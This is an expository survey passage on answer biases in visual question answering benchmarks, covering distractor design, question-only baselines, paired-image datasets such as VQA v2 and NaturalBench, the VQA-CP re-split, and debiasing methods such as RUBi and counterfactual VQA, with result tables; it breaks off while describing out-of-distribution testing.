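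Each kind of distractor removes one clue to the answer but leaves another. If all the distractors come from the same image, the options for "What vehicle is pictured?" might be "a train", "two men", "green" and "in the morning". Only one of these is a vehicle, and the network scored 84.1% with or without the image. If they all come from similar questions, the network could still score 55.0% from the picture and options alone.

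With both kinds of distractor, a network that saw only the options did little better than chance. The new test has seven options instead of four, so only the margins over chance, not the raw scores, are directly comparable. The options-only network's margin fell from 69% of the full network's margin to 9%. For the network with question and options, the share fell only from 82% to 62%. The better distractors had nearly eliminated the clues in the options, but the question still helped considerably in predicting the answer. The gain from adding the image rose from 7.5 points to 14.2.

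The method helped less on VQA, whose multiple-choice questions have 18 options. Agrawal and colleagues had included the ten most popular answers, among them "yes" and "no", in every list so that the options would not reveal the type of question. But the only sensible distractor for "yes" is "no", so new distractors make no difference to yes/no questions. When Chao and colleagues left those questions out, the gain from adding the image was 9.8 points with the original options and 15.5 with the new ones.

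They also argued that the new options made the advantage of sophisticated models obvious, but the evidence is modest. On VQA, an attention model's lead over the simple network grew from 1.4 points to 3.0. On Visual7W, it grew from 0.2 points to 0.8, and a second attention model remained slightly behind the simple network.

Automatically generated distractors can also be correct by accident. The measure that Chao and colleagues used gave "lady" and "woman" a lower similarity score than "cat" and "dog", so a synonym of the correct answer could get through the filter. People's accuracy fell by about four points on the new Visual7W options, although the larger number of choices may explain some of the drop.

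Answer options can still give the answer away, either through their text or through how well they match the image. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, found that a rule using only the text of the questions and options beat chance on all six video benchmarks they tested. Zhang, Li and Fernando (2025), in *Mitigating Easy Option Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, gave vision-language models the images or videos and the options from six benchmarks, but not the questions. The models averaged 61.11% with the questions and still averaged 51.57% without them, largely because the correct option tended to match the image or video better than the distractors did.

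Zhang and colleagues then generated distractors that fit the picture. On NExT-QA, a video benchmark with five options per question, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy without the question fell from 62.31% to 25.58%, close to the chance level of 20%. Its accuracy with the question also fell, from 79.56% to 50.36%. Some of that drop may come from distractors that are also defensible answers, and nobody ran a human study to check them.

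## Why questions predict their answers, and what paired images changed

Question-only networks answered about half of the free-form questions in the VQA dataset correctly. These questions come with no distractors, so the clues had to be in the questions. Researchers traced the clues to several sources, then tried to remove them by giving each question a second picture with a different answer.

### Where the predictability comes from

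Some answers, such as the colour of a banana, are predictable because the world is regular. Newer benchmarks also contain such questions. *NaturalBench* (2024), which introduces a benchmark of paired images, quotes "Is there a black giraffe in the image?" from an earlier test called MME. Anyone who knows what giraffes look like can answer this without seeing the image.

Questions also predict their answers because VQA's annotators looked at the picture as they wrote, and people seldom ask about a clock tower unless they can see one. Goyal, Khot and colleagues found in *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) that the answer is "yes" to 98% of the VQA questions that begin "Is there a clock". Answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a", without reading the rest, scores 87%.

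The same habit can favour "no". *Yin and Yang* (Zhang, Goyal and colleagues, 2015) studied yes/no questions about clip-art scenes, which the VQA dataset includes alongside its photographs. Twenty-two of the questions begin "Are there leaves on", and answering "no" to all of them scores 98.18%. Many of the scenes contain leafy trees, but people only thought to ask about leaves when they were missing.

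This effect is hard to guess without having seen the dataset. Agrawal and colleagues report that on "Is there" questions about photographs, people who could not see the picture scored 72.48%, while a question-only model scored 86.50%. Here too, the model had the advantage of training on the dataset's answers. Adding the image did not improve its score (86.37%).

Some types of question also have a popular default answer. "Tennis" is correct for 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", "2" for 39% of those that begin "How many", and "white" for 23% of those that begin "What color are the". These defaults probably reflect which photographs the dataset contains and what people choose to ask about them, since nothing about sport in general makes tennis the likeliest answer. The defaults also vary with the type of picture. The answer "2" makes up 26% of the answers to number questions about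 photographs but 40% for clip-art scenes. The clip-art library has no rain and no open doors, so the answer to "Is it raining?" and "Is the door open?" is always "no" for those scenes.

Finally, many questions follow templates, and a system can learn a likely answer for each template. Zhang and colleagues tested a rule that gives the most common training answer for a question's first four words. It scored 75.11% on the clip-art questions, compared with 68.67% for always answering "yes". A question-only neural network scored 78.90%, so the first four words were enough to achieve most of its gain over always answering "yes". Answers can be even easier to predict when people use templates to produce questions in bulk. In MME, the answer to "Does this artwork exist in the form of a painting?" is "yes" 97.5% of the time, and the answer to the same question about furniture is always "no".

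Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, tested the effect of wording directly by keeping 540 images fixed and varying the questions. A language model rewrote the original questions in three ways and also wrote a new set from the images alone. All 11 vision-language models did worst on the new set. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, fell from 69.3% on the original questions to 42.0%. Singla and colleagues interpret such drops as evidence that the new questions are harder to answer from their text alone. But when they removed the images, the six models they tested answered only 5–9% of the original questions correctly. Unless removing the images stopped the models from guessing, few of the original questions could be answered from their text, and most of the drop must have come from the new questions being harder.

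### How networks behaved on predictable questions

*Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (Agrawal, Batra and Parikh, 2016) tested what three networks had learned from the VQA dataset: the original VQA network, a network with attention, and the winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge, which combines attention with bilinear pooling, a more elaborate way of merging image and question features.

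In one experiment they cut the questions short and checked whether the networks already gave the same answer as they did to the whole question. In another they took the 263 questions that appear with at least 25 different images and counted how often each network gave the same answer to a question when the image changed.

| | Original VQA network | Network with attention | 2016 Challenge winner |
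|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the validation set | 54.13% | 57.02% | 60.36% |
| Questions with the final answer already in place halfway through | 40% | 49% | 45% |
| Repeated questions that got one answer on at least half of their images | 56% | 42% | 40% |

For the question "How many different directions are the benches facing?", the original network predicted "2" after the words "How many" and did not change its prediction over the rest of the question. The most common human answer was "3", but "2" still scored 90% because a few annotators had given it.

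Reaching an answer early is not always a fault, since the last words of a question sometimes add nothing. The results for yes/no questions are more worrying because the network with attention was as accurate after the first few words as after the whole question. Processing the remaining words with the picture did not improve its score.

Giving the same answer to different images is also sometimes correct. One of the repeated questions was "What covers the ground?", which people asked only when they saw snow. The original network answered "snow" every time and was always right. On questions where a network gave one answer to just over half of the images, its accuracy was 56%, 60% or 73%, depending on the network, which was higher than its overall accuracy in all three cases. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh note that this behaviour is in some sense "correct", because the training method rewards a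 network for capturing the statistics of its dataset.

A network that relies on the usual answer to a question goes wrong when the picture shows something else. In the original network's training data, the answer to questions about the colour of traffic cones was always "orange", and the network could not answer when the cones were green. About 74% of its errors were predictable from how much the correct answer differed from the answers to the most similar training examples.

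These experiments cannot show how much the networks ignored the images. If every photograph showed snowy ground, a network that examined the photographs would answer "snow" each time, and so could a network that ignored them. Distinguishing between these networks requires asking the same question about pictures with different correct answers.

### Changing the answer in clip-art scenes

Balancing the answers across a whole dataset can leave individual questions predictable, as the blind scores on COCO-QA had shown. Suppose half of the questions in a test are "Is there a clock?", always with the answer "yes", and half are "Is the man standing?", always with the answer "no". The answers are perfectly balanced, but a blind system can get all of them right. To lower the best possible blind accuracy, the answers have to be balanced within each question *q*, so that max_a *p*(*a*|*q*) is low.

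Zhang and colleagues did this by showing crowd workers a clip-art scene with a yes/no question and asking them to change the scene so that the answer flipped. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could drag the sun into open sky. Workers had to change as little as possible, starting with facial expressions and poses and adding or removing objects only as a last resort. The question also had to remain valid. For "Is the woman sitting on a couch?", workers could make the woman stand up but could not delete her.

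The original scene and the edited one form a complementary pair, in which the same question has a different correct answer for each image. Workers produced 10,295 new scenes for training and 5,328 for testing. The table compares a question-only network with two networks that also received the scene. One used a description of the whole scene, and the other focused on the objects mentioned in the question. The last two columns give pair accuracy, the share of complementary pairs for which the network answers the question correctly on both images.

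| System | Original training and test sets | Original training set, balanced test set | Balanced training and test sets | Pair accuracy, original training set | Pair accuracy, balanced training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant answer | 68.67 | 63.85 | 63.85 | – | – |
| Question only | 78.90 | 65.98 | 63.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Question and whole scene | 78.49 | 65.89 | 71.03 | 3.20 | 23.13 |
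| Question and relevant objects | 79.20 | 68.08 | 74.65 | 9.84 | 34.73 |

On the original test, the best network given the scene scored only 0.3 points higher than the question-only network. After training and testing on balanced data, the gap was 11 points, and the question-only network did slightly worse than always answering "no". A constant answer scores 64% on the balanced data instead of 50% because the VQA scoring rule is lenient.

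Scores are much lower when a network must answer both halves of a pair correctly. After ordinary training, the network that used the relevant objects scored 68.08% on the balanced test but got both halves right for less than 10% of pairs. Even after balanced training, the whole-scene network got both halves right for 23.13% of pairs, below the 25% expected from flipping a coin for each scene.

In the balanced test set, 20.48% of items had no counterpart with the opposite answer. Sometimes the clip-art library lacked what the worker needed, such as rain. More often, most of the ten people who answered the question about a new scene disagreed with the worker who had edited it. Zhang and colleagues removed all these items before calculating pair accuracy.

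### Why a blind system cannot get a pair right

The zeros in the table follow from how each pair is built, not from weak networks. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *Same Reward, Different Skills*.

Take *N* pairs. In pair *j*, the same question goes with image *a* and then with image *b*. Let *A*_a and *A*_b be the sets of answers that count as correct for each image, and assume that they have no answer in common. Let *C*_{j,a} be 1 if the system answers correctly for image *a* and 0 if it does not, and define *C*_{j,b} in the same way for image *b*. Then

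pair accuracy = (1/*N*) Σ_j *C*_{j,a} *C*_{j,b}.

1. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input. If it ignores the image, its input is the same for both halves of the pair, so it gives a single answer *u* to both.
2. The product *C*_{j,a} *C*_{j,b} equals 1 only if *u* is in both *A*_a and *A*_b.
3. No answer is in both sets, so the product is 0 for every pair, and so is the average.

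Ordinary accuracy counts the answers one at a time:

accuracy = (1/2*N*) Σ_j (*C*_{j,a} + *C*_{j,b}).

A blind system gives the same answer for both images in a pair, but the correct answers differ, so it can get at most one of them right. Its accuracy can therefore be as high as 1/2. On 100 yes/no pairs, a system that always answers "yes" gets 100 of the 200 answers right but never gets both answers in a pair right.

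Accuracy equals *P* + *O*/2, where *P* is the share of pairs with both answers right and *O* is the share with exactly one right. Two systems can therefore have the same accuracy but different values of *P*. A system that gets both answers right for half of the pairs and both wrong for the other half has an accuracy of 50%, as does one that gives the same answer for both images in every pair and is always right about one of them.

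The proof assumes that the system doesn't guess at random, that no answer is accepted for both images, and that the text is identical for both. A system that says "yes" at random with probability *p* each time gets a yes/no pair right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 1/4. For some yes/no questions in VQA, both answers can earn full marks, so a constant answer can succeed. In a multiple-choice test that shuffles the options separately for each image, a system that always picks the option labelled A will sometimes get both halves right.

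A pair accuracy of zero does not prove that a system ignores the image, either. It may use the image and misread it.

### Finding a second photograph

Editing a photograph was much harder in 2016 than moving clip art, so Goyal and colleagues looked for a second photograph instead. Their procedure, which produced VQA v2, had three steps:

1. For each VQA question, an image-recognition network found the 24 photographs most similar to the original.
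2. A crowd worker saw these photographs with the question and its original answer, and picked one on which the question made sense but had a different answer. For "What is the woman doing?", the new photograph had to contain a woman. If none of the 24 would do, the worker selected "not possible".
3. Ten other people answered the question about the new photograph.

This nearly doubled the dataset, to about 1.1 million question-image combinations. Goyal and colleagues then tested the three networks that Agrawal, Batra and Parikh had studied, along with a question-only network. They trained each on the original data, on a balanced set of about the same size, and on the full balanced set.

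| System | Trained and tested on v1 | Trained on v1, tested on v2 | Trained on half of v2, tested on v2 | Trained and tested on v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 27.38 | 24.04 | 24.04 | 24.04 |
| Question only | 48.21 | 41.40 | 41.47 | 43.01 |
| Original VQA network | 54.40 | 47.56 | 49.23 | 51.62 |
| Network with attention | 57.09 | 50.31 | 51.88 | 54.57 |
| 2016 Challenge winner | 60.36 | 54.22 | 56.08 | 59.14 |

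Every network trained on v1 lost between six and seven points on the new test. Goyal and colleagues took this as confirmation that the networks had been exploiting language priors. The question-only network never saw the photographs, yet it lost 6.8 points, about as much as the others. The whole drop can therefore be explained by answers being harder to predict from the questions, without assuming that the networks also struggled to tell apart the new test's pairs of very similar photographs.

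The image became more useful after retraining. The Challenge winner's lead over the question-only network was 12.2 points on v1 and 16.1 points on v2. But most of the winner's recovery seems to have come from more data. Switching to a balanced training set of the same size raised its score by 1.9 points, and using the full set added another 3.1.

Accuracy changed the most on yes/no questions, where the Challenge winner trained on v1 fell from 81.20% to 70.40%. The top four entries in the 2016 Challenge had been within 0.15 points of each other on yes/no questions, which led Goyal and colleagues to suspect that language priors were making very different systems look alike. Their results support this, since the Challenge winner led the network with attention by 1.2 points on v1's yes/no questions and by 5.6 points on v2's. On number questions, however, the two networks remained almost level.

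Goyal and colleagues also found that the network with attention, when trained on v1, gave the same answer to both photographs in 59.9% of pairs and got both right in 13.5%. Training on v2 raised pair accuracy to 17.7%. It also reduced identical answers, but only to 49.4% of pairs, even though the network's ordinary accuracy on v2 was 54.57%.

### What remained predictable in VQA v2

A question-only network scored 44.26% on the official v2 test set, compared with about 50% for a similar network on v1. Pairing images reduced the language prior but left much of it in place.

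One reason is that many questions were never paired with a second photograph that changed the answer. Workers selected "not possible" for 22% of questions, often because the question concerned something small that did not appear in the similar photographs. In other cases, photographs with a different answer were rare or possibly absent. Workers could hardly find a banana that was not yellow, and Goyal and colleagues doubted that COCO contained any photograph for which the answer to "Is the woman flying?" was "yes". For another 9% of questions, the most common answer for the new photograph was the same as the original answer. That leaves roughly seven questions in ten with two different answers.

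Even with a perfect pair, a blind system can get one of the two answers right. Out of 100 original questions, 69 have a true pair, which makes 138 items, and a blind system can get at most 69 of them right. Another nine questions have two photographs with the same answer, so it could get all 18 of those items right, as well as the 22 items without a second photograph. The ceiling is therefore roughly 109 out of 178, or 61%. The real figure differs somewhat because of partial credit and because some questions appear with many photographs, but a question-only score of 44% was still well below the ceiling.

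The defaults also survived in a weaker form. "Baseball" overtook "tennis" as the most common answer to "What sport" questions, and less common sports gained ground. Goyal and colleagues measured the change with entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are:

*H* = −Σ_a *p*(*a*) log *p*(*a*).

The entropy of the answers is zero if every answer is the same and highest if all answers are equally common. Adding paired images raised it by 56%, averaged over question types. But the answers were still unevenly distributed, so a network could still learn which ones were common for each question type. VQA-CP, a later re-split of the data, changed the answer frequencies between training and test so that this knowledge would no longer help.

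### Building balance into the questions

Dataset makers can control the answers more tightly when they generate the questions by computer. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016), in *CLEVR*, drew scenes of three to ten simple objects with random shapes, sizes, materials and colours. Because a computer placed the objects, it could also write questions about them and work out the answers. The questions came from 90 templates, such as "How many [colour] [material] things are there?". For each template, the program threw away questions whose answers were becoming too common, until the answers were roughly evenly spread.

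CLEVR avoids most of the sources of predictability in VQA because its objects have no usual colour and no person chooses what to ask about. On questions about an object's properties, a question-only network scored close to chance, which is 50% for size and material (two options each), 33.3% for shape (three options) and 12.5% for colour (eight options). The dataset's name refers partly to Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s who seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching him.

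CLEVR's drawback is that its scenes are very simple. Johnson and colleagues warn that a program tailored to CLEVR could do well on it and fail on real pictures, and they recommend using it alongside other datasets.

*GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) applied a similar method to photographs. It generated 22 million questions from scene graphs, which list the objects in a photograph with their properties and relationships, and then smoothed the distribution of answers by an adjustable amount. According to *NaturalBench*, this balancing discarded over 90% of the questions. A question-only network still scored 42.1%, against 54.1% for strong VQA models and 89.3% for people. Photographs have regularities that CLEVR's random scenes lack, and smoothing the answers only partly removes them.

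### Paired images in current use

NaturalBench returned to paired images and used newer models to automate most of the construction. It looked for pairs of photographs where an image-matching model matched one photograph with the other's caption. ChatGPT then read the two captions and wrote questions with different answers for the two photographs. Two people checked every answer, and NaturalBench kept only the items whose answers both accepted.

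Each test group has two photographs and two questions, and the correct answer changes with either one. A model that answers "yes" whenever it sees a particular photograph therefore fails just as surely as one that answers "yes" whenever it reads a particular question. These are some of the scores, including models added in 2025:

| | Single answers | Both images for a question | All four answers in a group |
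|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 68.9 | 39.6 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 64.4 | 39.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 67.5 | 47.3 |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 55.1 |
| People | 97.5 | 94.6 | 92.1 |

o3's accuracy was 0.861 and its pair accuracy was 0.734. Accuracy equals pair accuracy plus half the share of pairs with exactly one right answer, so o3 got exactly one answer right in about 25% of pairs and neither right in only about 1%. Every question has two possible answers, so getting exactly one right means giving the same answer to both photographs, apart from any replies that matched neither option. Nearly all of o3's errors came from these pairs.

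A model that gives the same answer for both photographs may still have used them. Suppose it puts the probability of "yes" at 90% for the photograph where "yes" is correct and 60% for the one where "no" is correct. It answers "yes" to both, although the image moved it in the right direction. NaturalBench tested for this by adjusting the threshold for each pair so that a model had to give different answers. GPT-4o's score on pairs rose from 65.0% to 94.0%. Chance also rises, from 25% to 50%, because two different answers are either both right or both wrong, but 94% is still far above chance. GPT-4o had usually detected the relevant difference, but a preference for one answer had outweighed it. The adjustment is useful for diagnosis but would be an unfair way to score a model, since it uses the fact that the two photographs belong together.

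*Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) applies the paired-image format to pathology slides and also tests models on 585 NaturalBench groups. It gives the expected scores for a model that ignores the image as 50 on single answers and 0 on groups. The group score is below the 6.3 expected from random guessing because such a model repeats its answer for both images, while a random guesser sometimes changes its answer correctly by chance.

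Ye and colleagues generate pairs from scratch, so they can control what each scene contains, as in CLEVR, and guarantee that it has a pair. One scene is a plot of eight labelled points with the question "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" The lowest point, K8, is at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1. In the second version, K8 has moved to (6, −1). It is still the lowest point, but the answer is now 6. The question and the other seven points stay the same.

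Some of their other pairs change the image without changing the answer. These reveal when a model changes its answer whenever anything in the picture changes, which ordinary complementary pairs may not reveal. The proof about blind systems does not apply to these pairs, because the same answer is correct for both images.

Their results without images show the difference between single answers and pairs. When they replaced the eight-point plots with a plain grey canvas, an untrained model with three billion parameters still answered 8% of the questions correctly, because it kept giving the same coordinate and was sometimes right. On a separate set of 600 pairs that ask for the coordinates of a named point, pair accuracy without the image was exactly zero.

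With the images, a larger version of the model got 76.8% of those 600 pairs right before further training and 94.8% after training on the generated scenes. Ye and colleagues compared it with a control trained on grey canvases early in training, when the control had barely improved. The gain was specific to this kind of plot. When the model had to read a marked value from a different type of plot or from a table, its pair accuracy changed by no more than about five points.

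## Changing the answer distribution, and training methods meant to resist it

Even with the paired images in VQA v2, a network could gain accuracy by learning the usual answer to each type of question, because the same answers were common in the test set. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) removed this advantage by moving existing questions between the training and test sets. The resulting datasets, one made from VQA v1 and the other from VQA v2, are called VQA-CP, for "changing priors".

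### How VQA-CP divides the questions

The procedure has three steps:

1. Pool the original training and validation questions.
2. Group together all questions that have the same opening words and the same correct answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong to one group if both answers are "white". If the dog is black, its question belongs to a different group.
3. Assign each group as a whole to either training or test, until the test set holds about a third of the data. While doing this, choose training groups that cover as many of the test set's words as possible.

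Suppose 100 questions begin "What sport", and the answer is "tennis" for 50 of them, "skiing" for 30 and "baseball" for 20. A random split gives training and test roughly the same mix, so a system that always answers "tennis" scores about 50%. VQA-CP might instead put all the tennis and baseball questions in training and all the skiing questions in the test, where the same system would score zero. In the real VQA-CP v1, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. In VQA-CP v2, the two answers are "tennis" and "baseball".

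The test answers are rarely new to the model. In VQA-CP v2, the 1,000 most common training answers cover 95.72% of the test answers. A model may well have learned "skiing" from questions such as "What is the man doing?", but it has not trained on "skiing" as the correct answer to a "What sport" question.

Yes/no questions have only two possible answers, so if the training set contains only the "no" group for some opening words, every test question with those opening words must have the answer "yes". Anyone who knows how VQA-CP divides the questions can therefore answer these test questions without the image by reversing the usual training answer.

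### How far standard models fell

Agrawal and colleagues trained and tested six systems on the ordinary datasets and on both versions of VQA-CP. The neural module network in the table assembles a different network for each question.

| System | VQA v1 | VQA-CP v1 | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for the question type | 35.13 | 8.39 | 32.06 | 8.76 |
| Question only | 48.23 | 20.16 | 43.01 | 15.95 |
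| Original VQA network | 54.40 | 23.51 | 51.61 | 19.73 |
| Neural module network | 54.83 | 29.64 | 51.62 | 27.47 |
| Stacked attention network | 55.86 | 26.88 | 52.02 | 24.96 |
| 2016 Challenge winner | 60.97 | 34.39 | 59.71 | 36.33 |

The system in the first row would score zero if annotators always agreed. It gets about 8% because some annotators gave the common training answer to test questions whose majority answer was different.

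Every network lost more than 20 points on the second version. The original VQA network lost 32, and its lead over the question-only network shrank from 8.6 points to 3.8. The Challenge winner lost 23, but its lead grew from 16.7 points to 20.4, so it was getting many of its answers from the image.

These losses do not measure how often a network failed to recognise what was in the picture. By Bayes' rule, the probability of answer *a* given question *q* and image *v* is

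*p*(*a*|*q*, *v*) ∝ *p*(*v*|*a*, *q*) · *p*(*a*|*q*).

In the example above, *p*(skiing|"What sport") is zero in the training data. A network that had learned the training probabilities perfectly would never answer "skiing", even with the skis in plain view. VQA-CP tests whether a model can set aside the answer frequencies it trained on, which is stricter than testing whether it uses the image.

Agrawal and colleagues also designed a network, GVQA, that separates recognising things from deciding what kind of answer to give. For "What color is the dog?", one part might detect "black", "dog" and "furry" in the relevant region, another part predicts that the answer should be a colour, and the network outputs "black". GVQA scored 31.30% on VQA-CP v2, against 24.96% for the stacked attention network they built it on. On VQA v2, it scored 3.8 points lower than that network. Most later work kept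 the existing networks and changed how they were trained or how they chose an answer.

### Training against a question-only adversary

Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, attached a small second network, the adversary, to a VQA network. The adversary receives only the VQA network's question vector and tries to predict the answer. The two networks train against each other:

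min_{VQA network} max_{adversary} (*L*_VQA − *λ* *L*_Q),

where *L*_VQA is the VQA network's error and *L*_Q is the adversary's. The adversary tries to make *L*_Q small. The part of the VQA network that encodes the question tries to make *L*_Q large, by removing whatever gives the answer away, while still keeping *L*_VQA small.

The number *λ* controls how strong this pressure is. If it is too high, the question vector loses even the information that "What color" calls for a colour. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore added a second term, to be made as large as possible:

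*H*(answer | question) − *H*(answer | question, image),

where *H* is the entropy of the predicted answers. This term favours question vectors that leave the adversary unsure and the full network confident.

On VQA-CP v2, the adversary alone raised the stacked attention network's accuracy from 24.96% to 27.24%, and both terms together raised it to 33.29%. Accuracy on VQA v2 fell by only 0.1 points. On the more biased VQA-CP v1, the gain was much larger, from 26.88% to 43.43%, but accuracy on ordinary VQA v1 also fell more, by 3.7 points.

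The method helped less with a newer design, the bottom-up attention network, which first detects objects in the image and then weights them according to the question. Its accuracy rose by only 1.4 points, to 41.17%. It gained 23 points on yes/no questions but lost more than 10 on questions whose answers are not yes, no or a number.

Removing language priors can also remove useful knowledge. *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering* (Grand and Belinkov, 2019) describes a network trained with adversarial regularization that struggled with a question that depends on knowing mustard is yellow. The network also answered "beach" to a question that called for an animal.

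### Reweighting examples with RUBi

Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, also added a question-only network, but used it to change how much the main network learns from each example. The question-only branch produces a mask, with a number between 0 and 1 for each possible answer. During training, the method multiplies the main network's scores by the mask:

*f*_masked(*v*, *q*) = *f*(*v*, *q*) ⊙ σ(*m*(*q*)),

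where *f*(*v*, *q*) holds the main network's scores, *m*(*q*) is the output of the question-only branch before σ turns it into the mask, and ⊙ means multiplying answer by answer.

Suppose the question is "What color is the banana?" and the mask favours "yellow". If the banana is yellow, the mask raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.80 to 0.94. The loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, falls from 0.22 to 0.06, so the main network learns little from the example. If the banana is green, the mask favours the wrong answer and raises the loss from 0.69 to 1.20, so the network learns more. After training, Cadene and colleagues discard the branch and use the main network alone.

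In the paper that introduced RUBi, the method raised the accuracy of the paper's own network from 38.46% to 47.11% on VQA-CP v2 but lowered it from 63.10% to 61.16% on VQA v2. Without RUBi, resampling the training questions so that answers were evenly spread within each question type raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 to 42.11%.

There was little sign that RUBi made the network attend to more relevant parts of the image. Cadene and colleagues compared the network's attention with maps of the regions that people found relevant. With RUBi, the rank correlation rose from 0.431 to 0.443 for this network and fell from 0.449 to 0.446 for the bottom-up attention network.

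### Combining the network with a bias-only model

In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) started with a model that predicts answers from the bias alone. For VQA, this model receives only the question type, such as "What color is the". They then trained the main network as one half of a pair, called a product of experts:

*p̂* = softmax(log *p* + log *b*),

where *p* holds the main network's probabilities and *b* those of the bias-only model. Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the probabilities, and softmax rescales the products so that they sum to 1. Training adjusts the main network to make *p̂* accurate. At test time Clark and colleagues use *p* and discard *b*.

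Suppose the only answers to some type of question are "white" and "black", and the bias-only model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the main network is undecided, the combined prediction is also 0.8 and 0.2. When the correct answer is "white", the combined prediction is already nearly right, so the main network has little to learn. To give "black" a combined probability of 0.8, the main network must itself give it a probability of 0.94, since

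(0.94 × 0.2) / (0.94 × 0.2 + 0.06 × 0.8) ≈ 0.8.

It can only do this reliably by finding evidence other than the question type.

The justification for multiplying the probabilities assumes that, once the answer *c* is known, the question type *x*_b gives no further information about the rest of the input, *x*_r. Bayes' rule then gives

*p*(*c*|*x*) ∝ *p*(*c*|*x*_r) · *p*(*c*|*x*_b) / *p*(*c*).

The bias-only model supplies *p*(*c*|*x*_b), and the main network learns *p*(*c*|*x*_r). Clark and colleagues drop the division by *p*(*c*) to remove the overall preference for common answers as well.

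The assumption often fails, and the plain product raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 only from 39.18% to 39.93%. If the main network can detect when the bias-only model is likely to be wrong, it may learn to cancel that model's prediction, and it keeps making this correction after the bias-only model is removed. In an artificial language task with three classes, the main network gave the class favoured by the bias an average probability of 22.5%, where an unbiased network would have given it 33%.

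A second version, "learned-mixin", lets the main network decide how much to rely on the bias for each example:

*p̂* = softmax(log *p* + *g*(*x*) log *b*),

where *g*(*x*) is a learned weight that cannot be negative. This raised accuracy to about 49%. Sometimes the network set *g*(*x*) close to zero and learned the bias itself, so Clark and colleagues added a penalty that forces it to use the bias-only model. Accuracy then reached 52%, but they had chosen the strength of the penalty on the test set, which they acknowledged as an important caveat. The penalty also reduced accuracy on ordinary VQA v2 by about seven points.

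### Subtracting the question's direct effect

*Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) kept the question-only branch at test time and subtracted its contribution. The aim was to remove misleading preferences, such as "yellow" for bananas, while keeping the knowledge that a question about colour needs a colour as its answer.

Their model gives every answer three scores: *z*_q from the question, *z*_v from the image and *z*_k from the two together. In one version, the combined score is log σ(*z*_q + *z*_v + *z*_k). The model then calculates what the score would have been if only the question had been available, by replacing *z*_v and *z*_k with a learned constant *c* that is the same for every answer. It chooses the answer with the largest difference:

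log σ(*z*_q + *z*_v + *z*_k) − log σ(*z*_q + 2*c*).

In causal inference terms, the first term is the total effect of the question and image, and the second is the direct effect of the question, both measured from the same reference point.

This calculation can reverse a preference instead of just cancelling it. Suppose *c* = 0 and, for a yes/no question, *z*_q is 2 for "yes" and −1 for "no". Suppose also that the image supports both answers equally, so that *z*_v + *z*_k = 1 for each.

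| Answer | Combined score | Question-only score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | −0.05 | −0.13 | 0.08 |
| No | −0.69 | −1.31 | 0.62 |

The combined score favours "yes", as the question does, but the difference favours "no". Whenever the image gives two answers the same support, and that support is greater than 2*c*, the formula gives a higher score to the answer that the question makes *less* likely. This works well on VQA-CP, where the usual answers to yes/no questions are reversed.

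The method raised the bottom-up attention network's accuracy to 53.55% on VQA-CP v2 with no loss on VQA v2. Another version applies σ to each of the three parts and multiplies the results, which makes the reversal much weaker. It reached 49.74%.

### Which questions improved

The table compares the methods on the bottom-up attention network. The first four score columns are for VQA-CP v2, and the last is for a network retrained on VQA v2.

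| Training method | All | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.74 | 42.27 | 11.93 | 46.05 | 63.48 |
| Adversary and entropy term | 41.17 | 65.49 | 15.48 | 35.48 | 62.75 |
| RUBi | 44.23 | 67.05 | 17.48 | 39.61 | – |
| Learned-mixin | 48.78 | 72.78 | 14.61 | 45.58 | 63.26 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 52.01 | 72.58 | 31.12 | 46.97 | 56.35 |
| Counterfactual, multiplied | 49.74 | 74.81 | 18.46 | 45.19 | 63.73 |
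| Counterfactual, added | 53.55 | 91.15 | 13.03 | 44.97 | 63.54 |

Almost all the improvement came from yes/no and number questions. On the remaining questions, where reversing the usual answer helps little, the best of these methods gained less than one point and most lost accuracy.

The 91.15% on yes/no questions is suspiciously high, since the same method scored only 82.51% on those in ordinary VQA v2. Supplementary results from Niu and colleagues help explain why. With a different base network, the additive version scored 90.61% on yes/no questions in the VQA-CP test set but 66.24% on held-out yes/no questions with the same answer frequencies as the training set. A network that had become better at reading images should have done well on both.

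Methods that add training examples, for instance by masking important objects or replacing the image, did better on the remaining questions. The best of these methods in Niu and colleagues' comparison scored 50.78% on those questions and 61.72% overall. Niu and colleagues did not compare their own method directly with these because the added examples change the training frequencies, and VQA-CP is supposed to test how a model handles the frequencies it is given.

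### High scores from random guesses

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, showed how easily a method could exploit the reversal. One of their systems ignores the image and picks answers at random, with each answer's probability inversely proportional to its count among the training answers for that question type. If the counts are 900 for "yes" and 100 for "no", it answers "no" 90% of the time.

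They also tested a standard bottom-up attention network and two modifications. The first returns the network's second choice instead of its top answer. The second, a random-image penalty, pairs training questions with unrelated images and penalises the network for giving the original answer a high probability. They held out 8,000 questions from VQA-CP's training set to measure how much accuracy each system had lost on the training answer distribution.

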